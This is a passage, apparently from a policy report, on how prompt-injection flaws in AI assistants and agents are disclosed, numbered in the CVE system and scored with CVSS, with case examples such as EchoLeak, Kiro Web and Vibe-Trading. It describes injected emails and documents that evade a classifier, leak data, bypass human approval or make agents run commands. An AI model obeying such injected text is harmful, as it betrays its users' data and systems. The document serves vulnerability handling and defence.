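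This programme does not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product in the EchoLeak case. Microsoft ran a separate bounty for it from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in a live hacking event. That bounty paid at most $8,000 for information disclosure. Findings outside a programme can still qualify under Microsoft's standard award policy.

A researcher can also do good work and receive nothing. Microsoft may decline to pay for a type of flaw if it is already looking for a broad fix. Anthropic is working on a general fix for bypasses of the command approval prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, and warns that it will probably close new reports of them as duplicates. It also pays only one bounty for several vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause. If Anthropic treated a model's tendency to follow injected text as the cause, many different attacks could count as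 one vulnerability.

Vendors have another reason to insist on proof, since AI has made it easy to write plausible reports. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Anthropic reserves the right to close theoretical reports produced by an AI or automated scanner. Requiring a working demonstration is a sensible filter, but it disadvantages researchers who have found a real injection that works only occasionally.

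### When several companies share a flaw

Suppose a small company sells an email assistant that runs on another firm's model. A customer connects it to a calendar plug-in from a third company. A stranger's email then causes the assistant to read private appointments through the plug-in and send them to an outside address.

All four parties could do something about the attack. The model maker could train the model to resist such emails, though this isn't guaranteed to work. The assistant's vendor could stop the assistant from contacting new addresses after it has read outside mail. The plug-in's supplier could offer narrower access to the calendar, and the customer could disconnect the plug-in. The assistant's vendor should usually act first because it controls whether the assistant can send data out. The model maker still needs to hear about the attack, since other products may have the same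 weakness.

Under current rules, a report may not always reach everyone who needs it. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI, but OpenAI's new category is for attacks on agents such as its own browser and ChatGPT Agent. A model weakness that a researcher can demonstrate only in Copilot may fit neither programme. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes third-party systems and directs researchers to the companies that run them.

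Vendors also assign some responsibility to customers. Microsoft's bounty for Microsoft 365 excluded flaws in agents that users had built insecurely. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files in the current folder without asking, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user who turned the mode on responsible for this. That is reasonable if the user understands the danger, but an attacker who plants instructions in one of those files would benefit from a choice the user made for convenience.

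Plug-ins increase the number of companies involved. Many connect to assistants through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP, including a way around security checks in an Amazon Web Services program. Suppliers had fixed the five flaws the firm made public, but many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed. The flaws were not in Anthropic's own systems, and the article does not present them as prompt injection, but they show how slow repairs can be when each supplier has to correct its own program.

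Piao, Li and Woods recommend that application vendors either forward relevant reports to the model maker or disclose which AI services they use, so that researchers can contact the model maker themselves. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, consider it unresolved who owns AI vulnerabilities and want an independent body to oversee reporting. Such a body could build on the work of CERT/CC, which already coordinates software flaws that affect many vendors. Neither proposal would require a flaw to be fixed by the company best placed to fix it.

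### Legal protection for researchers

Someone testing the web shop program can install a copy and attack that, but testing a hosted assistant usually means sending attacks to a company's live servers, which may be illegal without permission. Many disclosure policies therefore contain a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

Piao, Li and Woods found a safe harbour section in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others. Across the whole sample, including companies with no policy, about one vendor in five had such a section. The difference probably reflects the maturity of the companies that mention AI, since their policies were also more complete in almost every other respect.

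Anthropic's promise to protect researchers has typical conditions. Researchers must act in good faith, which Anthropic alone judges. They must not attack other people's accounts, keep any data they obtain, or make threats. To demonstrate an indirect injection, a researcher therefore has to act as both attacker and victim, using their own accounts. Microsoft likewise asks researchers to use test accounts and refers them to a legal safe harbour.

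A company can waive only its own right to sue, so its safe harbour does not bind prosecutors or the supplier of a plug-in that the same test reaches. OpenAI tells researchers who test risks from MCP to comply with the terms of service of any third parties. A single safe harbour gives researchers the least protection when they test attacks that combine tools from several suppliers, which are among the most important attacks to test.

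Policies also restrict what researchers can publish. Anthropic supports public disclosure in principle, but asks researchers not to tell anyone about a vulnerability until it gives them written permission. They can still report similar flaws to other companies. Participants in its jailbreak scheme sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to discuss jailbreaks, even ones Anthropic has fixed.

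Anthropic has cut its disclosure period for serious flaws it finds in other people's software from 90 days to 30, and to 45 for other flaws, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Aim waited about five months to publish EchoLeak. Under a 30-day limit, it would have published before Microsoft attempted its first fix.

### What the law requires

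Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report some vulnerabilities to the authorities. The Act deals with the security of "products with digital elements" and covers any manufacturer that sells them in the EU, wherever the company is based. The rest of the Act does not fully apply until December 2027.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty begins when a manufacturer learns that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the legal test, which requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available (European Commission, *Cyber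 Resilience Act*). Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents on a similar timetable.

These reports go through an online platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform was running by September, according to Markovic (2026) in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. The national team passes the information to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, though it can delay this in exceptional cases. The reports do not automatically become public, so they will not fill the gaps in CVE records. Anyone may also report voluntarily through the platform, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page.

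Neither the legal test nor the official guidance mentions prompt injection. The test is whether an attacker has exploited a vulnerability, by any technique, so it should cover an injection that steals data from an installed coding assistant. Coverage is less certain for an assistant that runs entirely on the vendor's servers, which may be a service rather than a product under the Act. A manufacturer might also argue that a model's tendency to follow injected text is not a vulnerability. Even if that argument succeeded, the theft could count as a severe incident, which ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines by its effect on the product's security, including the confidentiality of data.

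EchoLeak would not have triggered the duty to report an exploited vulnerability, because neither Microsoft nor Aim knew of any attacker who had used it. A flaw that only a researcher has demonstrated does not trigger the duty, and manufacturers have to report only the exploitation they know about.

Bieringer and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires reports that describe AI incidents by their harm and impact, not by the security weakness behind them. A report under that law could describe a leak of customer data without recording that prompt injection caused it.

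## When a prompt injection gets a CVE number

Manufacturers' reports under the Cyber Resilience Act do not automatically become public, so anyone who wants to know which AI products have had prompt injection flaws depends largely on the CVE list. A flaw appears there only if a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) decides it is a vulnerability and gives it a number. For prompt injection, that decision often requires judgement, and vendors' policies affect it.

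### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. An assistant fails on confidentiality if it sends private files to a stranger. It fails on integrity if it changes records or runs commands on a stranger's instructions, and on availability if an attacker can stop it from working.

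The definition also covers conditions that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The policy may be one the vendor has published or something any user would assume, such as that an email assistant will not forward the inbox to strangers.

This definition appears in version 4.0 of the program's rules for CNAs, which took effect in August 2024. The current version, 4.2.0, has the same main headings, but individual rules may have changed. Applied to prompt injection and jailbreaks, the 2024 rules give roughly these results:

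| What happens | CVE number? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A user persuades a chatbot to write a napalm recipe | Normally no | Behaviour with no security impact should not count |
| An email gets past the filter that screens for injections, but the model ignores its instructions | Normally no | Evading a detector should not count, unless, for example, the product claims to detect that specific pattern |
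| An email makes an assistant on its default settings send private files to a stranger | Yes | The attacker gains access, and insecure default settings should count |
| The same theft works only after an administrator turns off a well-documented safeguard | Normally no | Well-documented changes by an authorised user should not count |
| The same theft works against an assistant that a bank built for its own staff | Normally no | The product was never publicly available |

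Most of these rules are recommendations that leave room for judgement. If a CNA still cannot decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign a number so that people have a common name for the issue.

The REMS flaw exposed only a system prompt, but even that small loss was enough for a CVE number. VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the number, recorded a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. Its decision makes sense if OpsTree meant the prompt to be secret, since a vendor that publishes its system prompt would lose nothing from the same attack.

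### Whether the model or the product is at fault

When a model follows instructions hidden in a web page and the program around it then runs a harmful command, a CNA has to decide whether to list the model or the program as the vulnerable product. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for listing the program. It describes a model as a mathematical system stored in a file that other software loads and uses. A model given a hostile prompt still calculates its output in the normal way, so the paper places the fault with the program, which failed to control access to the model or to detect malicious input.

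NVIDIA also argues that a CVE number should help users find and repair a particular flaw. Every model is open to hostile prompts, so a number for one model would only describe a problem that all models share. NVIDIA allows a possible exception for a model whose training data someone has poisoned to plant a hidden trigger. That damage is specific to one file, and a number could help users identify it.

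Kiro Web, Amazon's hosted coding service, is a good test of this argument because the flaw depended on the model. According to Amazon's record, the agent could repeat an outside attacker's text to the user, and Kiro Web did not sanitise that text properly, so the attacker could run commands in a subscriber's hosted development environment. The record lists five models with which this could happen. CWE data links the record to the prompt injection entry. Amazon was right to list Kiro Web as the affected product and none of the models, because the same repetition would do no harm in a program that handled the output safely.

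NVIDIA's claim that the model behaves as designed is less convincing. A program with a buffer overflow also runs the code its developers wrote, but it is still vulnerable. NVIDIA's summary of the CVE definition also leaves out the part about security policies. If a company advertises a model that prioritizes the developer's instructions over text from a web page, and the model often does the reverse, the company has arguably broken an explicit policy.

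NVIDIA compares a model to a database, which is not at fault when a careless application passes it a hostile query. But, as David C argued, developers have no equivalent of parameterised queries for a language model.

The 2024 CVE rules offer a better way to decide how many CVE numbers to assign when products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If developers could have used that functionality securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number. If they had no secure option, one number covers all the products. A CNA that is unsure should assign separate numbers.

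Microsoft could have prevented the EchoLeak theft without changing Copilot's model, by closing the routes through which data left, so EchoLeak is a flaw in Copilot. Someone who believes that no product can safely let a model read strangers' text would have to favour a single CVE number for all products that do. That number would be accurate if the belief were right, but nobody could tell from it which product to repair. The rules therefore support NVIDIA's conclusion in most cases, whether or not its argument about design is right.

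#### Judging by the outcome

Another approach is to define a vulnerability by the harm it allows. Under this approach, a product has a vulnerability if a stranger can use it to read private data, whether the cause is a flaw in the code or the model's response to a prompt.

A flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, fits this approach well. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reproduces the record, CVE-2024-3303, published in February 2025. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, which is an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks. The record gives the first safe version in each of GitLab's three supported release series (17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2), so customers could act on it without knowing how the model worked.

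NVIDIA's approach would also give GitLab a CVE number, because GitLab is an application. The two approaches differ only over harm that no change to an application could prevent. Examples of such harm are hard to find, because the developers of most products can at least remove a tool or block a route for data to leave.

An attack's outcome alone does not determine how many CVE numbers to assign. EchoLeak was one theft that relied on what Ravia counted as three vulnerabilities, and Microsoft gave it one number. Under the 2024 rules, the count depends partly on whether a vendor can fix the flaws independently, which would allow separate numbers for the link filter and the Teams service. But conditions that produce a vulnerability only in combination count as one vulnerability under the same rules, and Microsoft could defend its choice on that ground.

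#### A separate system for AI

In *No CVE, no problem?*, Yonatan Keller, a product manager at the security company Zafran, argues that a CVE number suits a defect with a clear cause, affected versions and a patch, whereas prompt injection concerns the behaviour of a whole system. Keller thinks AI flaws need a common standard, which does not yet exist. Without shared identifiers, findings are scattered across blogs and advisories, and security teams cannot easily tell whether two reports describe the same flaw. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* makes the milder proposal of building new standards for AI vulnerabilities into the CVE Program and similar frameworks.

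Keller's main example is a set of seven issues in ChatGPT that attackers might have used to leak personal data. Keller says such cases typically get no CVE number because they lack a discrete defect to patch. But exposure of personal data meets the CVE definition, and EchoLeak, a leak from another hosted assistant, did get a number. OpenAI's policy on hosted products explains the missing numbers at least as well. A new register would have the same problem if it also relied on vendors to record flaws in their own services.

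The case for a separate system is stronger for problems that the CVE Program excludes, such as a jailbreak that works on many companies' models. Researchers and vendors would benefit from a shared name for the jailbreak even if nobody's data is at risk.

### What the AI Working Group has concluded

The CVE Program has been working on these questions since at least August 2023, when speakers from NVIDIA and Microsoft briefed its Board on AI vulnerabilities (CVE Program, 2023). A working group on AI took shape a year later. The topics it was considering included whether poor output from an AI product counts as a vulnerability and how to record affected versions of a service that its vendor updates at least daily (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Notes*, August 2024).

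By October the group had a partial answer on model output. According to notes from a CVE Program (2024) workshop, CNAs do not assign CVE numbers for poor responses from a language model, but a response that violates an explicit or implicit security policy could warrant one. The notes add that model providers are generally not specific about what their models will not generate, which makes a violation hard to establish.

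The CVE Program found it hard to agree on more detailed guidance. Its *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) record a Board member's warning in December 2024 that outside organisations might define the scope of AI vulnerabilities if the program did not. The group had just prepared a survey asking what should get a CVE number. The program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) report that the survey produced "surprisingly mixed results".

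In May 2025, a draft guidance document was circulating, and the group was planning tags to identify AI-related records (CVE Board minutes). The tags would let people find prompt injection cases that lack the right CWE label. By October the draft had become a "playbook" for organisations that release AI products, covering prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The CVE Board minutes for that month record the group's view that most issues arise in applications. NVIDIA holds the same view, but the two are not fully independent, since Erick Galinkin, who presented the group's work with a colleague at the 2024 workshop, works at NVIDIA. The group does not appear to have published a final playbook.

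#### Evading a filter and causing a breach

Keller reports that the group generally considers an injection that only evades detection ineligible for a CVE number, while one that causes a security breach, for example by exposing personal data, can be eligible. This account is second-hand, but it agrees with the 2024 rule on detectors.

In EchoLeak, Aim's researchers got an email past Microsoft's XPIA classifier, and Copilot then disclosed confidential data. The attack received a CVE number because of that disclosure. If it had only bypassed the classifier, Microsoft could have improved the classifier without issuing a number.

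The distinction is sensible, because attackers can reword an injection endlessly and a number for every wording would make the list unmanageable. But it creates a problem for products whose whole purpose is to detect injections. A vendor that advertises protection against "prompt injection" may not be claiming to detect a specific pattern. Under the 2024 rules, a customer who relies on that protection alone may therefore not get a public record when it fails, despite having good reason to want one.

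### How a CNA labels prompt injection

CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, draws on material that two contributors proposed in 2023. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024. CWE still lists the entry as "Incomplete", although its editors have revised it several times, most recently in October 2026.

The title of CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, uses wording from older kinds of injection. Neutralising input means making a database or operating system treat its special characters as ordinary text. CWE-1427 now belongs under CWE-77, command injection, where neutralising the input can solve the problem. According to the CWE-1427 entry, however, a model often has no way to tell malicious language from legitimate instructions. A product may therefore still have the weakness after its developer has done everything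 practical to neutralise the input.

The guidance for CWE-1427 reserves that label for improper neutralisation while the product builds a prompt. Indirect injection may need a different label if the main concern is that the product used a third-party source it should not have trusted. Jailbreaks and sensitive information placed in a prompt by accident may also need a different label.

This caution is needed because CWE labels should describe causes. At a workshop in October 2025, Connor Mullaly, who chairs the CWE group on root causes, said that the root cause is why a flaw arose, and that dozens of different weaknesses can lead to the same impact. The CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) add that identifying the correct cause helps developers fix the underlying mistake and lets analysts track trends. "An attacker stole data with a prompt injection" describes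 a method and a result, but the developer's mistake may have been something else.

With EchoLeak, a CNA could reasonably blame any of three mistakes: Copilot's failure to separate the email from its own instructions, the decision to search emails from strangers for answers to internal questions, or the incomplete link filter. Only the first clearly fits CWE-1427, but the guidance does not rule out the broader labels that Microsoft used instead.

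The guidance is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the entry. The longer description covers indirect injection, since it includes a warning that material from outside sources such as Wikipedia, including text that a product retrieves to answer a question, may be malicious. Two careful CNAs could therefore classify a poisoned web page differently, one choosing CWE-1427 because of the description and the other avoiding it because of the guidance.

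Amazon has used the label for quite different mistakes. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes an August 2026 record for Strands Agents Tools, a downloadable toolkit for building agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the step in which a person approves code before it runs. The flaw was in how one tool passed settings to another, and Amazon fixed it in version 0.8.5. Engineers can fix this kind of mistake completely, even if the model remains just as easy to mislead.

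### Who assigns the numbers

Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports more than 530 CNAs. GitHub alone had published over 7,000 CVE numbers by August 2026. Under the 2024 rules, other CNAs should accept a vendor's judgement that a vulnerability exists, but a vendor's refusal does not keep a public flaw off the list, because the Root can turn to another CNA. A vendor that disagrees can only dispute the record, and a participant in the 2024 workshop said that the program has no way to block an assignment.

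A company's products can also appear on the list if the company is not a CNA. In the REMS case, researcher Neel Saurabh Kotnis found the flaw, and details became public on 20 September 2026. VulnCheck reserved a number on 11 November and published the record about ten minutes later. The record links to the technical write-up and VulnCheck's advisory, but not to any advisory from OpsTree.

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products and services. Its policy, published by OpenAI (2025) on 20 November, limits the numbers it assigns in four ways:

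- It covers vulnerabilities that outsiders report, and not those that OpenAI finds through its normal internal security work.
- It excludes model safety issues such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses.
- OpenAI generally assigns numbers for software that it distributes, and generally does not for flaws on its own servers.
- The flaw must be exploitable and important.

The policy does not mention prompt injection. An injected instruction that steals files through a program on the user's computer would probably qualify for a CVE number, since the policy covers threats to the confidentiality of data. The same theft through ChatGPT would generally not qualify, because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers. If OpenAI had made Copilot, EchoLeak would probably have no CVE number unless someone else had pressed for one.

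The 2024 rules prohibit CNAs from refusing a number solely because of the type of technology, and they give cloud services and artificial intelligence as examples. They recommend a number if a flaw either requires action from others or could cause significant harm. A flaw that exposes private conversations to theft could meet the second condition even if it is on OpenAI's servers and customers can do nothing about it, which is a reason OpenAI could give for refusing a number.

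AI companies may soon assign more CVE numbers, though mostly for vulnerabilities their models find in other organisations' software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial for leading AI companies that find vulnerabilities this way. Participants must provide reproducible evidence, have people validate the findings, and identify each product by its code repository or download, which a purely hosted assistant may not have. They also cannot assign a number if the product's supplier is itself a CNA. Microsoft is a CNA, so a participant that found a prompt injection in Copilot would have to leave the decision to Microsoft.

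### Flaws on the vendor's own servers

Other large vendors are more willing than OpenAI to assign CVE numbers to flaws in hosted products. Microsoft began in June 2024 with flaws it rated critical, after the CVE Program revised its rules. At the CVE Program workshop that October, Microsoft's Lisa Olson presented examples that required no action from customers. Google had announced a similar practice by December, and the CVE Board discussed whether other CNAs might misunderstand what this required of them. EchoLeak got a number under Microsoft's practice, then only a year old, because it was a critical flaw in a hosted product.

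Amazon's Kiro Web record, CVE-2026-136267, is a more recent example. It covers the service from 18 May to 30 October 2026, and Amazon published it on 25 November. Customers had nothing to install, but a company that had used Kiro Web with one of the listed models between those dates could check its projects for commands that nobody there had meant to run.

The record is imprecise about which versions and models were affected. The description covers Kiro Web "before" 30 October, but the version field includes that day. Amazon introduces its list of models with "such as", so others may also have been affected. The models appear only in the written description, where software that matches vulnerabilities to a company's products is likely to miss them. The record also lacks the CVE Program's tag for products that exist only as hosted services, so anyone searching for hosted AI flaws by that tag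 will miss it. The 2024 rules required the tag, and the EchoLeak record has it.

Amazon gave the flaw two CWE labels, CWE-1427 and CWE-78, the entry for injecting commands into an operating system. The title mentions only the command injection. Using both labels is reasonable, because the attack needed a model that would repeat the attacker's text and a service that would mishandle it. Microsoft could have labelled EchoLeak the same way, with one entry for the prompt injection and another for the weakness that let the data out.

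### What gets no number

A flaw that nobody discloses does not get on the CVE list. The 2024 rules forbid CNAs to assign numbers to vulnerabilities they do not intend to publish, unless someone else has disclosed them or is expected to. A vendor that finds an injection itself, fixes it and tells nobody breaks no CVE rule. Vendors can also pay for a report without assigning a number, as Anthropic, Google and GitHub did with Guan's findings.

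In-house assistants are also missing from the CVE list. An agent that a bank builds to answer questions about its customers' accounts may use the same model as a commercial product and be just as easy to mislead. But outsiders cannot buy or download the agent, so the 2024 rules advise against assigning its flaws CVE numbers. An injection might become public as a data breach, if at all. The bank can still check the CVE list for flaws in the software it used to build the agent.

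A CVE record must name at least one affected product, which is harder when users assemble an agent themselves. Suppose someone connects an email reader, a document store and a messaging tool, each from a different supplier, to one assistant. A malicious email then causes the assistant to send documents to a stranger, although each tool worked as its supplier described. A CNA might name the assistant if its vendor should have required approval before the assistant sent anything out. If the user had switched that approval off, the vendor could blame a documented settings change, and no product would be left to name.

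Even when a product is at fault, it may have no vendor left to confirm the flaw. At the July 2026 CVE Program forum, Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools now find vulnerabilities in abandoned projects, where it is unclear who should assign a CVE number. A CNA of last resort may have to decide with incomplete technical information. Larson was talking about software in general, but an abandoned plug-in that still feeds text to people's AI assistants would pose the same problem.

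The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has begun to look at these gaps. It recently became a CNA, initially only for its own software tools. Its CSAI Foundation is separately organising work to coordinate vulnerabilities specific to agents, according to SecurityBrief.

### What happens after publication

Since NIST narrowed its work on the NVD in April 2026, how much attention it gives a new record has depended largely on the product. NIST may well prioritize a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot as a flaw in software the government uses. It probably will not prioritize one in a small vendor's monitoring product, such as REMS, so users may get only what the CNA wrote.

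CNAs usually fill in the main fields. At the 2025 CVE Program workshop, Jerry Gamblin reported that more than 85% of them provided full severity scores and CWE data, though fewer included software identifiers and patch details. Jay Jacobs of Empirical Security distinguished between a complete record and one useful for making decisions. A completed field can also be wrong. On 3 December 2026, IBM published a record that applied the label CWE-1427 to a flaw in its IBM i operating system that, by its description, has nothing to do with language models.

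CISA still adds a short assessment to many records, covering whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much control it would give. CISA assessed the Kiro Web record within an hour and a half of publication, reporting no known exploitation and rating the attack not automatable and the technical impact total. For REMS, it noted that a proof of concept existed and rated the impact partial. Neither assessment changed the CWE label or listed the AI model involved. Under the 2024 rules, CNAs should correct materially wrong information and anyone can dispute a record, so a mistaken label can remain until a reader notices it and persuades the CNA to change it.

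## How severity is scored

Most CVE records carry a CVSS score from 0 to 10, and many companies use it to decide what to patch first. Scores below 4.0 count as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or above as critical. Scorers choose values for eight "base metrics", such as whether the attacker needs an account, and a formula turns those values into a score. Several of the values are hard to choose for prompt injection, and changing just one can turn a high score into a critical one.

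### The CVSS 3.1 formula

Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, list the weight of each value in version 3.1:

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
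| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.50 for low and high if the scope changes) |
| User Interaction | Whether someone other than the attacker must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the harm reaches beyond the vulnerable component's own security boundary | Unchanged or changed (this selects the formula) |
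| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The first four metrics determine exploitability, which is how easy the attack is. The last three determine its impact. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives these steps for a flaw with unchanged scope:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction
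- Combined loss = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)
- Impact = 6.42 × combined loss
- Base score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10

The last step always rounds up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. A flaw with no impact scores 0, however easy it is to exploit. If the scope changes, a different impact formula applies and the total also rises by 8%.

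A flaw in Vibe-Trading, an AI agent from the developer HKUDS, illustrates how the formula works (CVE-2026-114107). An attacker could plant instructions in a document or web page, and when the agent read them, the model could write commands that the software ran as root, the account with full control of the machine. Nobody had to approve the commands, and the software had no list of permitted ones. VulnCheck published its choices as a vector, a string of abbreviations such as "AV:N", which means that the attack vector is the network. VulnCheck judged that the attack works over the network, has low complexity and needs no account, but does need some action by a user. It rated the scope as unchanged and all three losses as high.

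- Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84
- Combined loss: 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915
- Impact: 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87
- Base score: 5.87 + 2.84 = 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8

Each additional kind of loss adds less to the impact score than the one before. The score is 3.60 with one high loss, 5.18 with two and 5.87 with all three. An injection that only steals data causes one kind of loss, but it can still have about 60% of the impact score of one that takes over the machine.

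FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) requires anyone who publishes a score to include the vector, so anyone can repeat this calculation. The vector records the scorer's choices but not the reasons for them.

### Two injections, scored 8.8 and 3.7

Vikunja is an open-source task manager. Its veans component copied project titles and task descriptions into the instructions of a developer's coding agent. Another member of the project could therefore write a title that made the agent alter the developer's code or run commands. VulnCheck also scored this flaw (CVE-2026-123498), giving it 3.7. The table shows how the score changes from Vibe-Trading's to Vikunja's as one metric is changed at a time.

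| Change | Score after the change |
|---|---|
| Vibe-Trading's values | 8.8 |
| Attack Complexity from low to high | 7.5 |
| Privileges Required from none to low | 7.1 |
| Availability loss from high to none | 6.4 |
| Confidentiality loss from high to low | 5.4 |
| Integrity loss from high to low | 3.7 |

The three impact metrics account for about two-thirds of the gap.

The difference in required privileges comes from the products. An attacker must already be a project member with write access in Vikunja, whereas in Vibe-Trading it can be anyone who gets the agent to read a page or document.

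The difference in complexity scores seems to be a matter of judgement. Vikunja placed the attacker's text inside a block of instructions that the agent treated as authoritative, and loaded it automatically when a session started. If anything, that should make the attack more reliable than one hidden in an ordinary web page. VulnCheck may have reasoned that the agent might ignore the text, but Vibe-Trading's agent might also ignore an attacker's text.

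The difference in impact ratings is partly justified. Vibe-Trading ran commands as root without approval, while the damage through Vikunja depends on the developer's coding agent, which may run with fewer powers or ask first. But Vikunja's rating of no availability loss implies that an attacker who can run commands on a developer's machine could not delete anything, which is hard to justify. If VulnCheck had kept only the difference in privileges, Vikunja would have scored 8.0.

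Another record under CWE-1427 shows how much the impact ratings matter. VulDB, also a CNA, scored a prompt injection in the open-source program DeepSeek-Reasonix (CVE-2026-123653). It chose the same exploitability values and scope as VulnCheck chose for Vibe-Trading, but rated all three losses low, which gives 6.3. VulDB links to an exploit write-up whose file name includes the words "command execution". A company that patches high-scoring flaws first would patch Vibe-Trading before DeepSeek-Reasonix, though the gap in scores may reflect the scorers' habits as much as the danger.

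### What version 4.0 changes

Version 4.0 adds a metric called Attack Requirements, which covers conditions in the target system that must exist for the attack to work. It distinguishes passive user interaction, where the victim only uses the product as usual, from active interaction, where the victim must do something specific and deliberate. It also replaces Scope with separate ratings for losses in the vulnerable system and in any "subsequent" systems. Experts ranked groups of similar vectors, and instead of applying the earlier simple formula, a calculator looks up the group's score and adjusts it for the particular vector.

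One example is CVE-2026-115415, a vulnerability in Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's toolkit for building agents. The toolkit's environment tool lets an agent read settings on its host machine, which may include cloud credentials and other keys. The tool normally masks these secrets, but a crafted prompt could turn the masking off. When Amazon scored the vulnerability's impact, it rated only the loss of confidentiality above zero.

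Under version 3.1, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 and the exploitability is 2.84, as for Vibe-Trading. The sum, 6.43, rounds up to 6.5. Under version 4.0, Amazon kept Attack Complexity low but marked Attack Requirements as present and User Interaction as active, and the score fell to 5.9.

Version 4.0 can also raise a score. The flaw in the same toolkit's Python tool let an attacker bypass human approval. Its record under CWE-1427 shows that Amazon scored it 8.1 under version 3.1 and 9.2 under version 4.0. A company that treats only critical flaws as urgent would treat this one as urgent only if it used the version 4.0 score.

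The two Strands records are hard to reconcile. Both describe an attack through "a crafted prompt", yet Amazon scored the attack on the environment tool as requiring user interaction and the attack on the Python tool as requiring none. Under version 3.1, it also rated attack complexity low for the environment tool and high for the Python tool. The Python tool's vulnerability would have received 8.8 instead of 8.1 if Amazon had scored its exploitability like the environment tool's.

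CVSS 4.0 distinguishes some flaws that version 3.1 scores identically. Vibe-Trading and Kiro Web have the same 3.1 vector and both score 8.8, but under version 4.0 Vibe-Trading scores 8.7 and Kiro Web 7.5. Amazon marked Attack Requirements as present for Kiro Web, which makes sense because the attack worked only with agents running particular models. Amazon also marked user interaction as active, whereas VulnCheck marked it as passive for Vibe-Trading.

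### Is reading an email user interaction?

In an indirect injection, the victim often does nothing unusual. In EchoLeak, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieved the attacker's email. Microsoft and the NVD both scored this as requiring no user interaction. VulnCheck scored Vibe-Trading as requiring interaction, although there too the user only needs to have the agent read a document.

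Scoring a vulnerability as requiring user interaction can lower its score considerably. Vibe-Trading would score 9.8, which is critical, if it were scored as requiring none. If EchoLeak were scored as requiring user interaction, Microsoft's score for it would fall from 9.3 to 8.2, and the NVD's from 7.5 to 6.5.

Under version 3.1, "required" is the better answer for user interaction in both EchoLeak and Vibe-Trading. CVE Find's *CVE-2020-1733* defines the metric as a requirement for "a human user, other than the attacker," to take part in the compromise. An employee who must query Copilot before anything happens fits that wording. Stored cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants code in a web page and a visitor's browser runs it, is a close precedent. Scorers normally mark it as requiring interaction, even though the victim only opens a page. The argument for "none" is that the victim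 has no suspicious link to avoid and no warning to heed, so advice to be careful would not help. An agent that reads incoming mail overnight, with nobody present, needs no user interaction.

Version 4.0's passive level fits ordinary use of an assistant well. VulnCheck has used it for Vibe-Trading, Vikunja and LangAlpha, another agent that runs commands planted in web content.

### Attacks that work only sometimes

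CVSS has no field for the probability that an attack works. In version 3.1, a scorer who wants to account for unreliability has to use Attack Complexity, which can only be Low or High. Low means that an attacker can expect repeatable success. An injection that works 2% of the time does not meet that description against a single target, though it may across thousands of targets.

A high rating would lower Vibe-Trading's score from 8.8 to 7.5. The reduction would be the same whether the attack succeeded half the time or once in a hundred attempts, so a customer could not tell from the score how often the attack succeeds.

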